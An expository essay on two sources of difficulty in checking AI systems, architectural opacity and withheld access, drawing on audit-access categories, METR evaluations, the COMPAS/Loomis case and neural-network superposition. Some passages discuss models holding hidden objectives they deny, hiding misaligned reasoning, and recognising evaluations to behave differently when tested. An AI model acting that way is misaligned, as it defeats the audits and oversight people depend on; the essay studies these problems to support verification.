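# Architectural opacity and withheld access as two separate reasons why AI systems are hard to check

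## The parts of an AI system and who can see them

A language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible next fragment of a text is, and it writes whole answers by repeating that step. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude combine language models with other software, and people use them for tasks such as answering medical questions, drafting legal documents and programming. Hospitals, employers, insurers and regulators who depend on such a product often need to check what its maker says about it. This is hard for two separate reasons. A trained model is difficult to understand even for someone who has all of its files (architectural opacity), and whoever holds the files may not let others see them (withheld access).

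The builder of a model is the group that trained it, and the owner is whoever controls what other people may see of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are each both the builder and the owner of their models. A firm can also run a model that another firm trained, and it may then have the weights and usage records but know very little about the training. An outside party is anyone who has to rely on the builder or the owner for information.

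### From question to answer

Suppose someone types "Can I take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets?" into a company's chat service. The service first puts a system prompt before the question, which is a set of standing instructions written by the company. The company might ask the model to keep its answers short, recommend seeing a doctor, or avoid certain subjects. A business that builds a product on another company's model normally writes its own system prompt.

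The text then passes through filters. These are separate programs, usually much smaller than the model, that score text for forbidden content and can block it. One filter may examine the question and another the answer. A refusal from a filter can look to the user just like one from the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that an auditor who sees only questions and answers cannot study the filters apart from the rest of the system. Some services also keep several models and use a router, which is software that picks which model receives the question.

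Inside the model, the text becomes a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In the simplest kind of layer the calculation is

a = f(Wx + b)

where x is the list of numbers coming in and a is the list going out. The architecture is the plan of the calculation: how many layers there are, how they connect, and what the fixed function f is. The weights are the numbers in W and b, which the network learned in training. The activations are the intermediate results, such as a. Real language models also contain more complicated layers that mix information between different positions in the text, but the division into plan, learned numbers and intermediate results stays the same.

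A model's weights are numbers, often many billions of them, stored in a file that a thief could copy. The model uses the same weights for every user. Its activations are the values it computes while processing a particular text, and the server normally discards them afterwards. Anyone who has the architecture and the weights can compute the activations for any question.

The last layer gives a score z to every token in the vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

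pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature gives nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring token, and a high one makes the choice more random. The software draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next. The reader sees the drawn tokens but usually not their probabilities, so a "yes" with a probability of 51% looks the same as one with 99%.

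Many current models write reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. In it they might list the common types of blood-pressure drug and how ibuprofen interacts with each. Some services show this text, while others show a summary or nothing. The answer then passes the output filter and reaches the screen. The service also writes logs, which may record the question, the answer, the model version and whether a filter intervened.

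### Behind the model

The weights start out as random numbers. Training code feeds the network text from the training data, compares its prediction of each next token with the actual token, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The builder repeats this an enormous number of times, then continues with a smaller, more selective set of data, such as example answers or human ratings of the network's attempts. The data can come from existing public collections, web crawling, customers' use of the company's products, licensed archives, people hired to write examples, and other AI models.

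During training, the builder saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, and may train variants from them for different purposes. One product name can therefore refer to several sets of weights. Before release, the builder tests the model for abilities, errors and dangers. The internal results may include methods, transcripts and failures that never appear in the published summary.

### Who normally sees what

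A company that both builds and owns a system can look at all of this. Outside evaluators, whom companies invite to test a model, see much less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they can often only send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the reasoning text, and that they receive limited technical information, which they often cannot confirm. The non-profit METR tests models for dangerous capabilities without compensation, though it discloses in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and tokens (usage credit).

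For a model whose weights the owner keeps private, the usual pattern is roughly the following, with a good deal of variation between companies.

| Part | Builder and owner | Outside evaluator, paid or unpaid | Customer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Filters | Yes | Their effects; sometimes a version without them | Their effects | No |
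| Architecture | Yes | Rarely in detail | Rarely in detail | Rarely in detail |
| Weights | Yes | No | No | No |
| Activations | Yes | Rarely | No | No |
| Reasoning text | Yes | Sometimes in full | Varies by service | No |
| Answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only what users share |
| Logs | Yes | Own tests | Own conversations | No |
| Training data | Yes | Summary at most | Published summary, if any | Published summary, if any |
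| Training code | Yes | No | No | No |
| Internal test results | Yes | Sometimes a summary or a yes/no statement | Published summary | Published summary |

Some companies disclose far more than others. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of public disclosure, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Five of them (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta) had published the weights, but only IBM had released code that others could use to train and run the model. A company that publishes a model's weights can still keep almost all of the model's history private. Training data was the least disclosed part. On five items covering its size, languages, subject areas, outside access and replicability, the average score was 15%, and eight companies scored zero.

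### Four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues sort the access an auditor may receive into four kinds, including black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Black-box access lets the auditor design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the output probabilities or some of the activations. The extent of this view depends on how much the owner provides. White-box access is unrestricted, so the auditor has the weights, the activations and the gradients (how much a result would change if a particular weight or input changed slightly), and can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples.

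An auditor with grey-box access can run every test that black-box access allows, and an auditor with white-box access can run every grey-box test. Casper and colleagues place "de facto" white-box access just below full white-box access. It lets the auditor run any procedure on the model through an interface but not copy the weights.

Outside-the-box access, the fourth kind, covers what surrounds the model: training data, source code, documentation, deployment details, and internal test results. It is separate from the ranking above because an auditor can have plenty of it without any access to the model itself. Someone who downloads published weights can examine every number in the network but often can't see any of the training data.

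Actual arrangements mix these kinds of access. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access through an interface to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, whose name suggests it lacked the usual guardrails. This amounts to black-box access to two variants. OpenAI also supplied the raw reasoning text, a setup guide for outside assessors and answers to a questionnaire. The guide and the answers count as outside-the-box access.

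Researchers disagree about how to classify access to the reasoning text. Charnock and colleagues, who base a policy proposal on these categories, list it under black-box access, while Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count it as grey-box. The latter also put training data under white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues treat it as outside the box. The classification of fine-tuning varies too, with Charnock and colleagues allowing some of it at the grey-box level. Two audits with the same label may therefore have relied on different material, so a list of the parts the auditor received is more informative than the label. Casper and colleagues' older scheme seems better on training data, since some companies publish a model's weights without its data.

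### Verifying, being told and understanding

Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. They distinguish it from evaluation, which covers any activity that measures or describes a system or the organisation that runs it. Their definition does not specify what evidence may be used for the confirmation. In the strict sense, verifying a claim means establishing it with evidence that does not depend on the word of the party making it.

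Much of what outside evaluators know fails that test, because the company told them. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR also published a table listing the key assumptions behind its risk assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max next to the OpenAI assertions that supported them. One assertion was that there had been no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its reasoning text. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" had increased its confidence that its results for GPT-5 were not misleading.

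That increase in confidence may well be reasonable, because a company takes a risk when it gives an evaluator a specific false statement. Its own staff can expose it, and a specific statement is easier to disprove later than a vague one. But the company could still be lying or mistaken, and the evaluator cannot tell by reading the statement. This makes METR's table useful, because it shows which conclusions depend on OpenAI's statements being true.

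Understanding a system means knowing how it produces its outputs, which is different from verifying a claim about it. An examiner who writes 100 new arithmetic problems and marks the answers herself can verify that a model solves at least 90 of them without knowing how it does so. An engineer may understand every layer of a published architecture and still have to take the company's word that its product uses that architecture.

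### Three sample claims

Three claims that an owner might make about a model will serve as test cases, because each depends on different parts of the system.

The first claim is "this is the model we tested". Customers and regulators read the test results, but they deal with whatever is running on the owner's servers today. The tested model and the running one can differ without any bad intent. Charnock and colleagues observe that a model may change significantly in the last weeks before release, so that the public gets a different version from the one evaluators received. An owner may also serve a compressed copy, with the weights rounded to fewer digits to cut computing costs. The claim is also ambiguous, because "the model" may mean only the file of weights, while a customer usually cares about the whole system. The claim can be true of the weights even when a new system prompt, a weaker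 filter or a change in the router makes the service behave differently from the one in the test report.

"It was not trained on these records" is a claim about the model's past. The records might be a hospital's patient files, an author's books, a company's private code or the questions of a public test. A model trained on test questions may score well from memory, yet none of the 13 companies in the study by Wan and colleagues disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. The claim covers every stage of training and every source of data, so one overlooked batch makes it false. It also has to specify whether indirect exposure counts. If another model learned from the records and then wrote practice material for this one, some of their content may have entered the training data even though the records themselves did not.

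The third claim is "it has no hidden objective", where a hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues but does not reveal when asked. A model might favour one supplier's products whenever it gives purchasing advice and deny any preference. The claim is about what the weights would do in every situation the model could encounter, including ones that no tester has thought of. The owner cannot look this up in any document, and may sincerely believe the claim and be wrong. OpenAI's assertion to METR about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was narrower and covered what the company had done in training. A company can report that truthfully even if the training produced a goal that nobody intended.

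## Two sources of opacity and how to tell them apart

If a model's owner gave outsiders all its files, they could usually find out whether a hospital's patient records were in the training data, but they still could not establish that the model has no hidden objective.

Architectural opacity means that a system's structure and learned representations make it hard to understand, even after the owner has disclosed every file. Withheld access means that someone who holds the weights, code, data or records does not let others see them. Which one applies depends on both the system and the question. An outsider may be unable to learn what data went into a language model because the owner withholds that information. Even the builder cannot fully explain one of the model's answers, because of architectural opacity.

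### Two tests

The disclosure test is whether a competent outsider could answer the question if the owner handed over everything, including the weights, data, code, logs, the software used to analyse them, and whatever its staff know. If so, withheld access is the only obstacle. If not, there is another obstacle, which with a neural network is often the architecture. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford warn that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works, and the disclosure test separates the two.

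The owner test is whether the owner can answer the question now. If it can, outsiders lack the answer because the owner has not shared it in a form they can check.

The tests usually agree, but they can differ when the owner has never looked for the answer. Suppose nobody at a company has searched its training data for a certain author's books. The company can't say today whether the data includes them, but an outsider with the data could run the search. The obstacle for the outsider is therefore withheld access, even though the company doesn't know the answer either. The opposite result, where the owner knows something that an outsider with full access could not work out, should not occur. If it seems to, the owner has probably not given the outsider everything.

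The answer to both tests is yes for the claim "this is the model we tested", because the owner can compare the file it tested with the file it runs, and so could anyone else who had both files. For "it was not trained on these records", the answer is yes if the owner kept a complete record of the training data. For "it has no hidden objective", the answer to both is no, because no one, including the owner, can reliably read all of a network's goals from its weights.

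### How others have divided the problem

Much of the philosophical discussion starts from a definition in Paul Humphreys's 2009 paper on computer simulations in science. Under this definition, which Greif quotes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge about it. The process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

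This definition covers both a defendant who is not allowed to see the formula behind a risk score and an engineer who can see every number in a network but cannot make sense of them. It does not distinguish the withheld access in the first case from the architectural opacity in the second. The notion of essential opacity does not separate them either, because architectural opacity may be temporary. Better tools might let people read a network that nobody can read today.

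Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which deals with systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three causes of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms together with the scale at which people use them. The first is withheld access, and the third is close to architectural opacity. The disclosure test doesn't cover technical illiteracy because it assumes a competent outsider, but illiteracy remains a serious obstacle for a defendant or patient who can't afford an expert.

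In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) defines a "black box" as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary, and some models are both. When a model is complicated but public, she writes, people at least know which variables it uses and what form it has, and can try to analyse its parts, whereas they may not even be able to query a simple model that is proprietary.

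Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2022) divides transparency by level instead. A person may know the algorithm, how programmers implemented it in code, or how that code ran on particular hardware and data. For example, someone could know a language model's published architecture without knowing what code the company runs or which version of the weights produced a particular answer. These levels help specify what a person does not know, but the reason they do not know it could be secrecy or complexity at any level.

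The term "architectural opacity" comes from Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*. They list eight sources of opacity in three groups:

- Architectural: complexity and foreign representation.
- Analytical: missing skills and background knowledge, missing tools, and lacking resources such as time, money or computing power.
- Socio-technical: dependence on other people's expertise, lost knowledge, and intentional concealment.

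Complexity, on this account, depends on how many elements a system has and how they interact. Foreign representation means that a system stores information in a way that people don't. A network might learn something that matches the human concept "tree" but spread it over many neurons, each of which also helps represent other things (superposition). It might also respond to subtle patterns in an image that mean nothing to people, in which case there may be no human concept that matches the representation.

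Mann and colleagues also suggest an order of questions for finding the source of opacity. The first is whether somebody is concealing the system on purpose, and the second is whether the relevant experts understand it. If they do, the opacity probably comes from something laypeople lack. If they don't, possible sources include complexity and foreign representation. This order is sensible for an engineer, but an auditor who finds concealment should still ask the second question. A company may be concealing a network that its own experts can't read, in which case an auditor who skipped that question would expect too much from disclosure.

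Müller's *Deep opacity in AI* (2025) comes closest to the owner test. Opacity is "shallow" when, for instance, a bank rejects a credit-card application without giving reasons that it could find out. It is "standard" when the experts cannot explain the output either, and "deep" when they could not possibly know. Müller's main example of deep opacity is privacy. No expert can guarantee that a dataset is anonymous, because a future method, or a combination with another dataset, may identify the people in it. The question of whether a dataset is anonymous therefore fails the disclosure test for a reason unrelated to the structure of a neural network. Proving architectural opacity requires showing both that the disclosure test fails and that the structure causes the difficulty.

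### COMPAS and State v. Loomis

The best-known dispute over withheld access concerns a fairly simple piece of software. The Wisconsin Supreme Court set out the facts in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors in La Crosse County accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less severe charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the others, but under the plea agreement the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

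The judge ordered a background report, which included an assessment by COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Northpointe, now called Equivant, designed the tool to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose it for statewide use in 2012. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from one to ten, for the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending.

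Loomis's scores were high on all three. The report explained that such scores compare a person with a group of similar people and do not predict what that person will do. It also cautioned against using them to decide the severity of a sentence or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment, and imposed consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

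Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know how COMPAS compared a defendant's history with that of other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge answered that the sentence would have been the same without the scores, which had only corroborated other findings.

On appeal, Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process (fair legal procedure) because the secret method kept him from checking the scores' accuracy, because he had a right to an individual sentence, and because COMPAS took gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal in July 2016, holding that judges may consider the scores within certain limits and that other, independent factors had supported the decision. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds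 use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports that the vote was 7–0, and that the tool's developer did not design it for sentencing and would not disclose the algorithm. Under the ruling, the scores must come with warnings about the tool's limitations, according to the news organisation ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016). The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

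In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the Wisconsin court refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief. One justice disagreed with the refusal in a concurring opinion, arguing that courts will need more such briefs as they rely more on data. But the brief would have been Northpointe's own account of its product, and nobody in the courtroom could have checked it without the algorithm.

Thompson's questions are clear cases of withheld access. Northpointe presumably knew which population it had used, and a statistician with the formula and the data could have worked out how the comparison worked. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) likewise describes the barrier as legal, since any reviewer with statistical training could have assessed the tool if given access. The warnings the court required may make judges more careful, but they don't answer any of Thompson's questions.

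### What simple rules can predict

Could COMPAS have needed a complicated method to predict well? The evidence suggests otherwise. Experts designed it from surveys and their own knowledge, without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could interpret the model if it were public. She compares it with a model produced by CORELS, a program that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. CORELS looks for the rule list f that minimises

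(1/n) Σᵢ 1[f is wrong about person i] + λ · size(f)

where n is the number of people in the data and size(f) is the number of rules. The first term is the share of people the list gets wrong. The number λ is the price of a rule: with λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Using data from Broward County, Florida, the program found a list that predicts an arrest within two years for

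- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences,
- anyone with more than three prior offences,

and no arrest for everybody else. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet Rudin reports that the two have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the Broward County data. Rost cites a further comparison, in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found COMPAS only marginally better than untrained volunteers at predicting reoffending.

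Loomis objected to the use of gender. Anyone who reads the published list can see that sex matters only between the ages of 18 and 20, so he could have disputed that specific rule. With COMPAS, he could not find out how much his sex mattered or whether it had changed his score. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. A judge who assumes that the score includes the crime's seriousness could give that seriousness too little weight.

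Equal accuracy does not show what COMPAS computes, however, because two models can agree on most people and still use different factors. Rudin makes this point against ProPublica, whose journalists fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. She thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond these correlations. A statistician with the formula could have checked whether race was an input.

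Secrecy also makes small mistakes hard to catch. Rudin calculates that if the people filling in the COMPAS survey get 1% of the entries wrong, more than half of the surveys will contain an error. For 130 independent entries, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A defendant who finds a wrong entry still can't tell whether it changed the score.

### The argument that they are distinct

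The case for treating architectural opacity and withheld access as separate sources has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Withheld access can occur without architectural opacity.
2. Architectural opacity can occur without withheld access.
3. Where both occur, removing one leaves the other in place.
4. Therefore they are distinct sources of opacity.

Four kinds of system illustrate the premises.

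| | Experts could understand it if they had everything | Experts could not fully understand it even then |
|---|---|---|
| Owner has published it | A published scorecard | An open-weight language model |
| Owner keeps it private | COMPAS | A closed frontier model |

COMPAS supports premise 1, with a small reservation. Hardly anyone outside the company has seen its formula, so the belief that it is simple rests on its documentation and on outside analysis of its scores. But the premise does not depend on COMPAS. If a company had kept the three CORELS rules secret, nobody outside could have read them, even though they are simple enough for a schoolchild to understand.

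The open-weight model is an imperfect example for premise 2 because its owner has usually kept the training data private, so outsiders still lack the access to answer questions about the data. Better evidence is that the engineers who trained a model can't fully explain its outputs, even though they have full access. This is why Müller counts the programmers among the people to whom such a system is opaque.

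The table also helps with premise 3. If the owner of a closed frontier model published everything, the model would move up one cell, but it would still be hard to read. If somebody invented a perfect method for reading networks, the model would move one cell to the left. Its owner could then understand it completely, but outsiders couldn't use the method without access to the model.

The two sources of opacity are distinct, but removing one may reduce the other. Published weights let many more researchers study a network, and some of them may find new ways to read it. Outsiders may also be unable to tell which cell of the table a private system belongs in. During California's 2018 wildfires, a proprietary machine-learning model from the company BreezoMeter rated the air as good when other measurements showed it was dangerously bad. Rudin doubts that the public will ever learn why. An expert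 with access to the files might have found the fault in an hour, or even BreezoMeter's own engineers might never have understood it.

### Objections

Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, group secrecy and complexity together as access opacity. By their definition, people have access when they can locate an element of the system and work out its role in the whole. Someone who has the weights but can't interpret them therefore lacks access, just like someone who has never seen them. Facchini and Termine attribute access opacity to the designers' transparency policies, the person's knowledge and skills, and the complexity of the system. They also insist that opacity depends on the person and the purpose. Some neuroscientists who study vision find deep neural networks more transparent than systems of explicit rules, because the networks suggest how something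 like a brain could carry out the task.

Facchini and Termine's grouping is reasonable for describing a person's situation, since a defendant who can't assess a score is equally stuck whatever the reason. But an auditor who wants to change the situation needs to know the cause, and Facchini and Termine themselves list the causes separately. The tests have to allow for their good point about persons and purposes, which is why the disclosure test refers to a particular question and a competent outsider. Auditors who disagree about who counts as competent may also disagree about whether a system is architecturally opaque.

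Their discussion also shows that opacity can start with the training data. Builders may hide the data, but even a published dataset can be too large and varied for anyone to check its reliability. Preparing data for a network can also make it unintelligible and impossible to restore. Disclosure would not fully solve the last two problems because they come from the size and format of the data, so they resemble architectural opacity more than secrecy.

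When an owner says nobody could understand its model, Rudin's work suggests that this complexity may be as much the owner's choice as secrecy is. A company can't easily charge for a model made of three short rules. Outsiders could also reverse-engineer a very simple secret model, which gives its owner a reason to make it complicated. Rudin also argues on technical grounds that simpler models often exist. A finite set of data usually allows many models of nearly the same accuracy (a "Rashomon set"), and if this set is large and varied, it probably contains one that people can interpret.

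That may well be true of many risk scores, but how a difficulty arose doesn't settle what would remove it now. Handing over the files of a complicated model already in use does not make the model simpler, so the disclosure test still gives a different result than it does for COMPAS. Rudin's evidence is also strongest for tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of convictions. She accepts that deep learning brought large gains in image recognition, though her group has built more readable image networks that are about as accurate. None of her examples is a system that can write text on any subject.

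Rudin's objection matters more for deciding who is to blame. An owner that could have used a readable model of equal accuracy has a poor excuse for using an unreadable one. She considers a rule against black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. Disclosure laws alone would not have this effect, since a company could obey them by publishing something nobody can read.

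Rost argues that some AI systems require a further category. He distinguishes six forms of opacity in AI governance. Forced disclosure can remove "proprietary" opacity but not "adversarial" opacity, which arises when a system detects an evaluation and changes its behaviour in response. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised evaluations with an accuracy approaching 80%. He argues that even an evaluator with all the weights and training logs might be unable to determine what such a model will do in use.

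By the criteria used here, a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere is a case of architectural opacity. The cause of the difference is in the weights, which don't change when somebody inspects them, so an evaluator who could read them fully would find it. Rost is right that this case is worse than ordinary complexity. Evaluators can check most complicated systems by testing their behaviour, without understanding their inner workings, but this becomes unreliable if the model recognises the test.

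This reply works less well against one version of Rost's case. If a company trains its next model on text that includes published audit reports, disclosure could change the system that auditors will face. But this would happen only through further training, and the audit would still be correct about the earlier model. Rost made all the ratings in the study himself and offers the patterns he found as hypotheses for others to test.

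### Three hard cases

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights but keeps the software that its own researchers use to interpret them. Outsiders have every number in the network but still can't answer questions that the company can. The obstacle to answering those questions is withheld access, although it looks like architectural opacity. The owner test gives a yes, and so does the disclosure test if "everything" includes the software. For questions that the software can't answer, the obstacle is still the architecture. Mann and colleagues use "missing tools" both for tools that nobody has created and for tools that exist but that the person who needs them can't get. An auditor should distinguish the two, because asking the owner helps only if the tool exists. Outsiders might also build equivalent software themselves, which would remove the access obstacle without any decision by the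 owner.

Lost training records are harder to classify. If a company deleted its data after training, or the only engineer who knew how a dataset was assembled has left, the company can't say whether a hospital's files were in it, and handing over everything that remains would not help. Nobody is withholding the answer, and the network's structure did not cause the loss. Mann and colleagues treat lost knowledge as a separate source of opacity. Their example is COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s that many businesses still use although the last generation of its programmers is retiring. Architectural opacity and withheld access are still distinct, since the argument for separating them doesn't depend on their being the only two sources. In practice, an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has lost its records or only says it has. Proper documentation prevents the loss, but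 only if it is made while the knowledge still exists.

If a service hides a model's reasoning text, a user who wants to know what the model wrote faces withheld access, or what Müller would call shallow opacity, because the owner has the text and could share it. If the service deletes the text after each answer, the problem is lost records. A user who wants to know why the model gave its answer has a harder question, because the reasoning text is itself an output of the model and may leave out what determined the answer. Rudin makes a similar point about explanations of risk scores, which can match a model's predictions while including factors that the model never used. An auditor could still search the full text for signs of a hidden objective, but finding none wouldn't rule one out, since the model might not have written it down.

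## Why a fully disclosed neural network stays hard to read

Someone with a network's architecture and weights can repeat its calculation for any input but still can't say what most of the numbers mean, because of how networks are trained and how they store information.

### Nobody wrote the behaviour down

In ordinary software, a programmer writes instructions in a language designed for people to read, names the variables and may add comments. If the program rejects a valid loan application, another programmer can look for the line that caused it. The people who build a neural network write only the training code and the general calculation for each layer, neither of which contains anything about loans. The network's behaviour comes from weights set during training, and nothing in the training procedure favours weights that a person could read.

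Training does not favour the reasons the builder had in mind either. Tran recalls in *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) that image models have mistaken huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background. Wolves had presumably often appeared with snow in the training pictures, so relying on the snow reduced the error. The training code would have been the same if the models had relied on the animals' faces.

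A single weight in a neural network usually has no meaning by itself, and often neither does a single neuron. Size adds to the work, since a person reading one weight per second would need about 32 years to read a billion of them. But size alone doesn't explain the difficulty. A phone book with a billion entries would be easy to use, because each entry means something by itself.

### Information lies across many neurons

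A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". A network would be easier to read if each feature had its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons in image networks match a single feature, such as a curve in a certain position, but that this seems rare in large language models.

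Many researchers think of a feature as a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern across several neurons that grows stronger or weaker with the feature. This view is called the linear representation hypothesis. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen". The hypothesis may not hold for every feature of every network.

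Rotating the directions that represent features can make simple information hard to read from individual neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), illustrates this with two features and two neurons. Suppose "French" sets the neurons to (1, 0) and "dog" sets them to (0, 1). Each neuron then has an obvious meaning. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, so that "French" gives (0.71, 0.71) and "dog" gives (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron now has the same value for both features, so its value alone doesn't distinguish them. The network has lost no information, since 0.71 times the first value plus 0.71 times the second is about 1 for "French" and 0 for "dog". But a reader must know the directions to do this calculation, and the file of weights doesn't list them.

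Applying the activation function to each neuron separately makes a network's features more likely to line up with its neurons, but Elhage and colleagues stress that they often don't. Chance may be part of the reason. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and others in which the random starting weights happened to put several features on one neuron, and training then reinforced the overlap even though the network had enough neurons to keep the features apart.

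### Features share neurons

A network can also store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Three features fit into two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

When the features have strengths f₁, f₂ and f₃, the two neurons hold the sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃

The next layer reads a feature back by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. It then applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

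With only the first feature on, the neurons hold (1, 0). The three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negatives to 0 gives 1, 0 and 0, which matches the input exactly. With the first two features on, the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87). The first readout is 0.5 × 1 + 0.87 × 0 = 0.5, the second is 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.5, and the third is −1. Both active features read at half strength because their directions partly oppose each other, an effect called interference.

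| Features on | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readouts | After cutting negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| First | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Second | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Third | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| First and second | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Neither neuron stands for one feature. The first responds to all three, and its value of −0.5 could mean the second feature or the third. The second neuron's value is 0.87 whether the second feature is on alone or together with the first. A reader who knew the directions, and knew that features are always fully on or off, could correct the half-strength readings. But as Shi and colleagues point out, no method can distinguish "all three" (the last row) from "none", because the neurons hold the same values in both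 cases.

Training can still arrive at such an arrangement because most features are absent most of the time. For example, a text about blood pressure is rarely also about wolves and French grammar. Shi and colleagues calculate the benefit for an even smaller case, with two features in one neuron. Each feature is on with probability p, and their directions are 1 and −1. The network makes a mistake only when both are on and cancel out, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other would give an error of p. For p = 0.01, the error from ignoring a feature is 0.01, fifty times the 0.0002 from sharing the neuron.

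Elhage and colleagues observed this when they trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer neurons and then reconstruct it. When the features were on all the time, a network with two neurons stored the two most important of five features at right angles and dropped the rest. When five equally important features were each on 5% of the time, it stored all five, in directions that formed a regular pentagon. Networks without the ReLU at the end never stored more features than they had neurons.

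The same paper says it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a neuron which responds to several things doesn't prove superposition. The rotated example above has such neurons without superposition. An auditor who finds the right directions after a rotation can recover every value exactly, but superposition leaves interference even if the auditor knows every direction.

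In a real network, nobody has the list of directions. Researchers have to estimate them from the activations or the weights, and according to Shi and colleagues, a set of directions can reproduce the activations accurately without being the set that the network uses. The list may also be very long, because the number of features a layer could in theory store grows exponentially with its number of neurons if only a few features are active at once.

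### Layers combine features non-linearly

Without the function f, adding layers would not make the network harder to read. Two layers would compute W₂(W₁x), which equals (W₂W₁)x, so a hundred layers would reduce to one table of numbers showing how much each input adds to each output.

A neuron's nonlinear activation function can leave no single correct way to divide its output among its inputs. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where each input is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. When both are 1, changing either one to 0 lowers the output by 1, so by this measure each input accounts for the whole output.

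Each ReLU in a neural network either passes a number on or replaces it with zero. As long as the same ReLUs output zero, the network acts as one linear formula. When an input changes this pattern, a different formula applies. A network with 300 ReLUs could have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of them may never occur, but an accurate explanation of one answer may be wrong for a question that triggers a different pattern.

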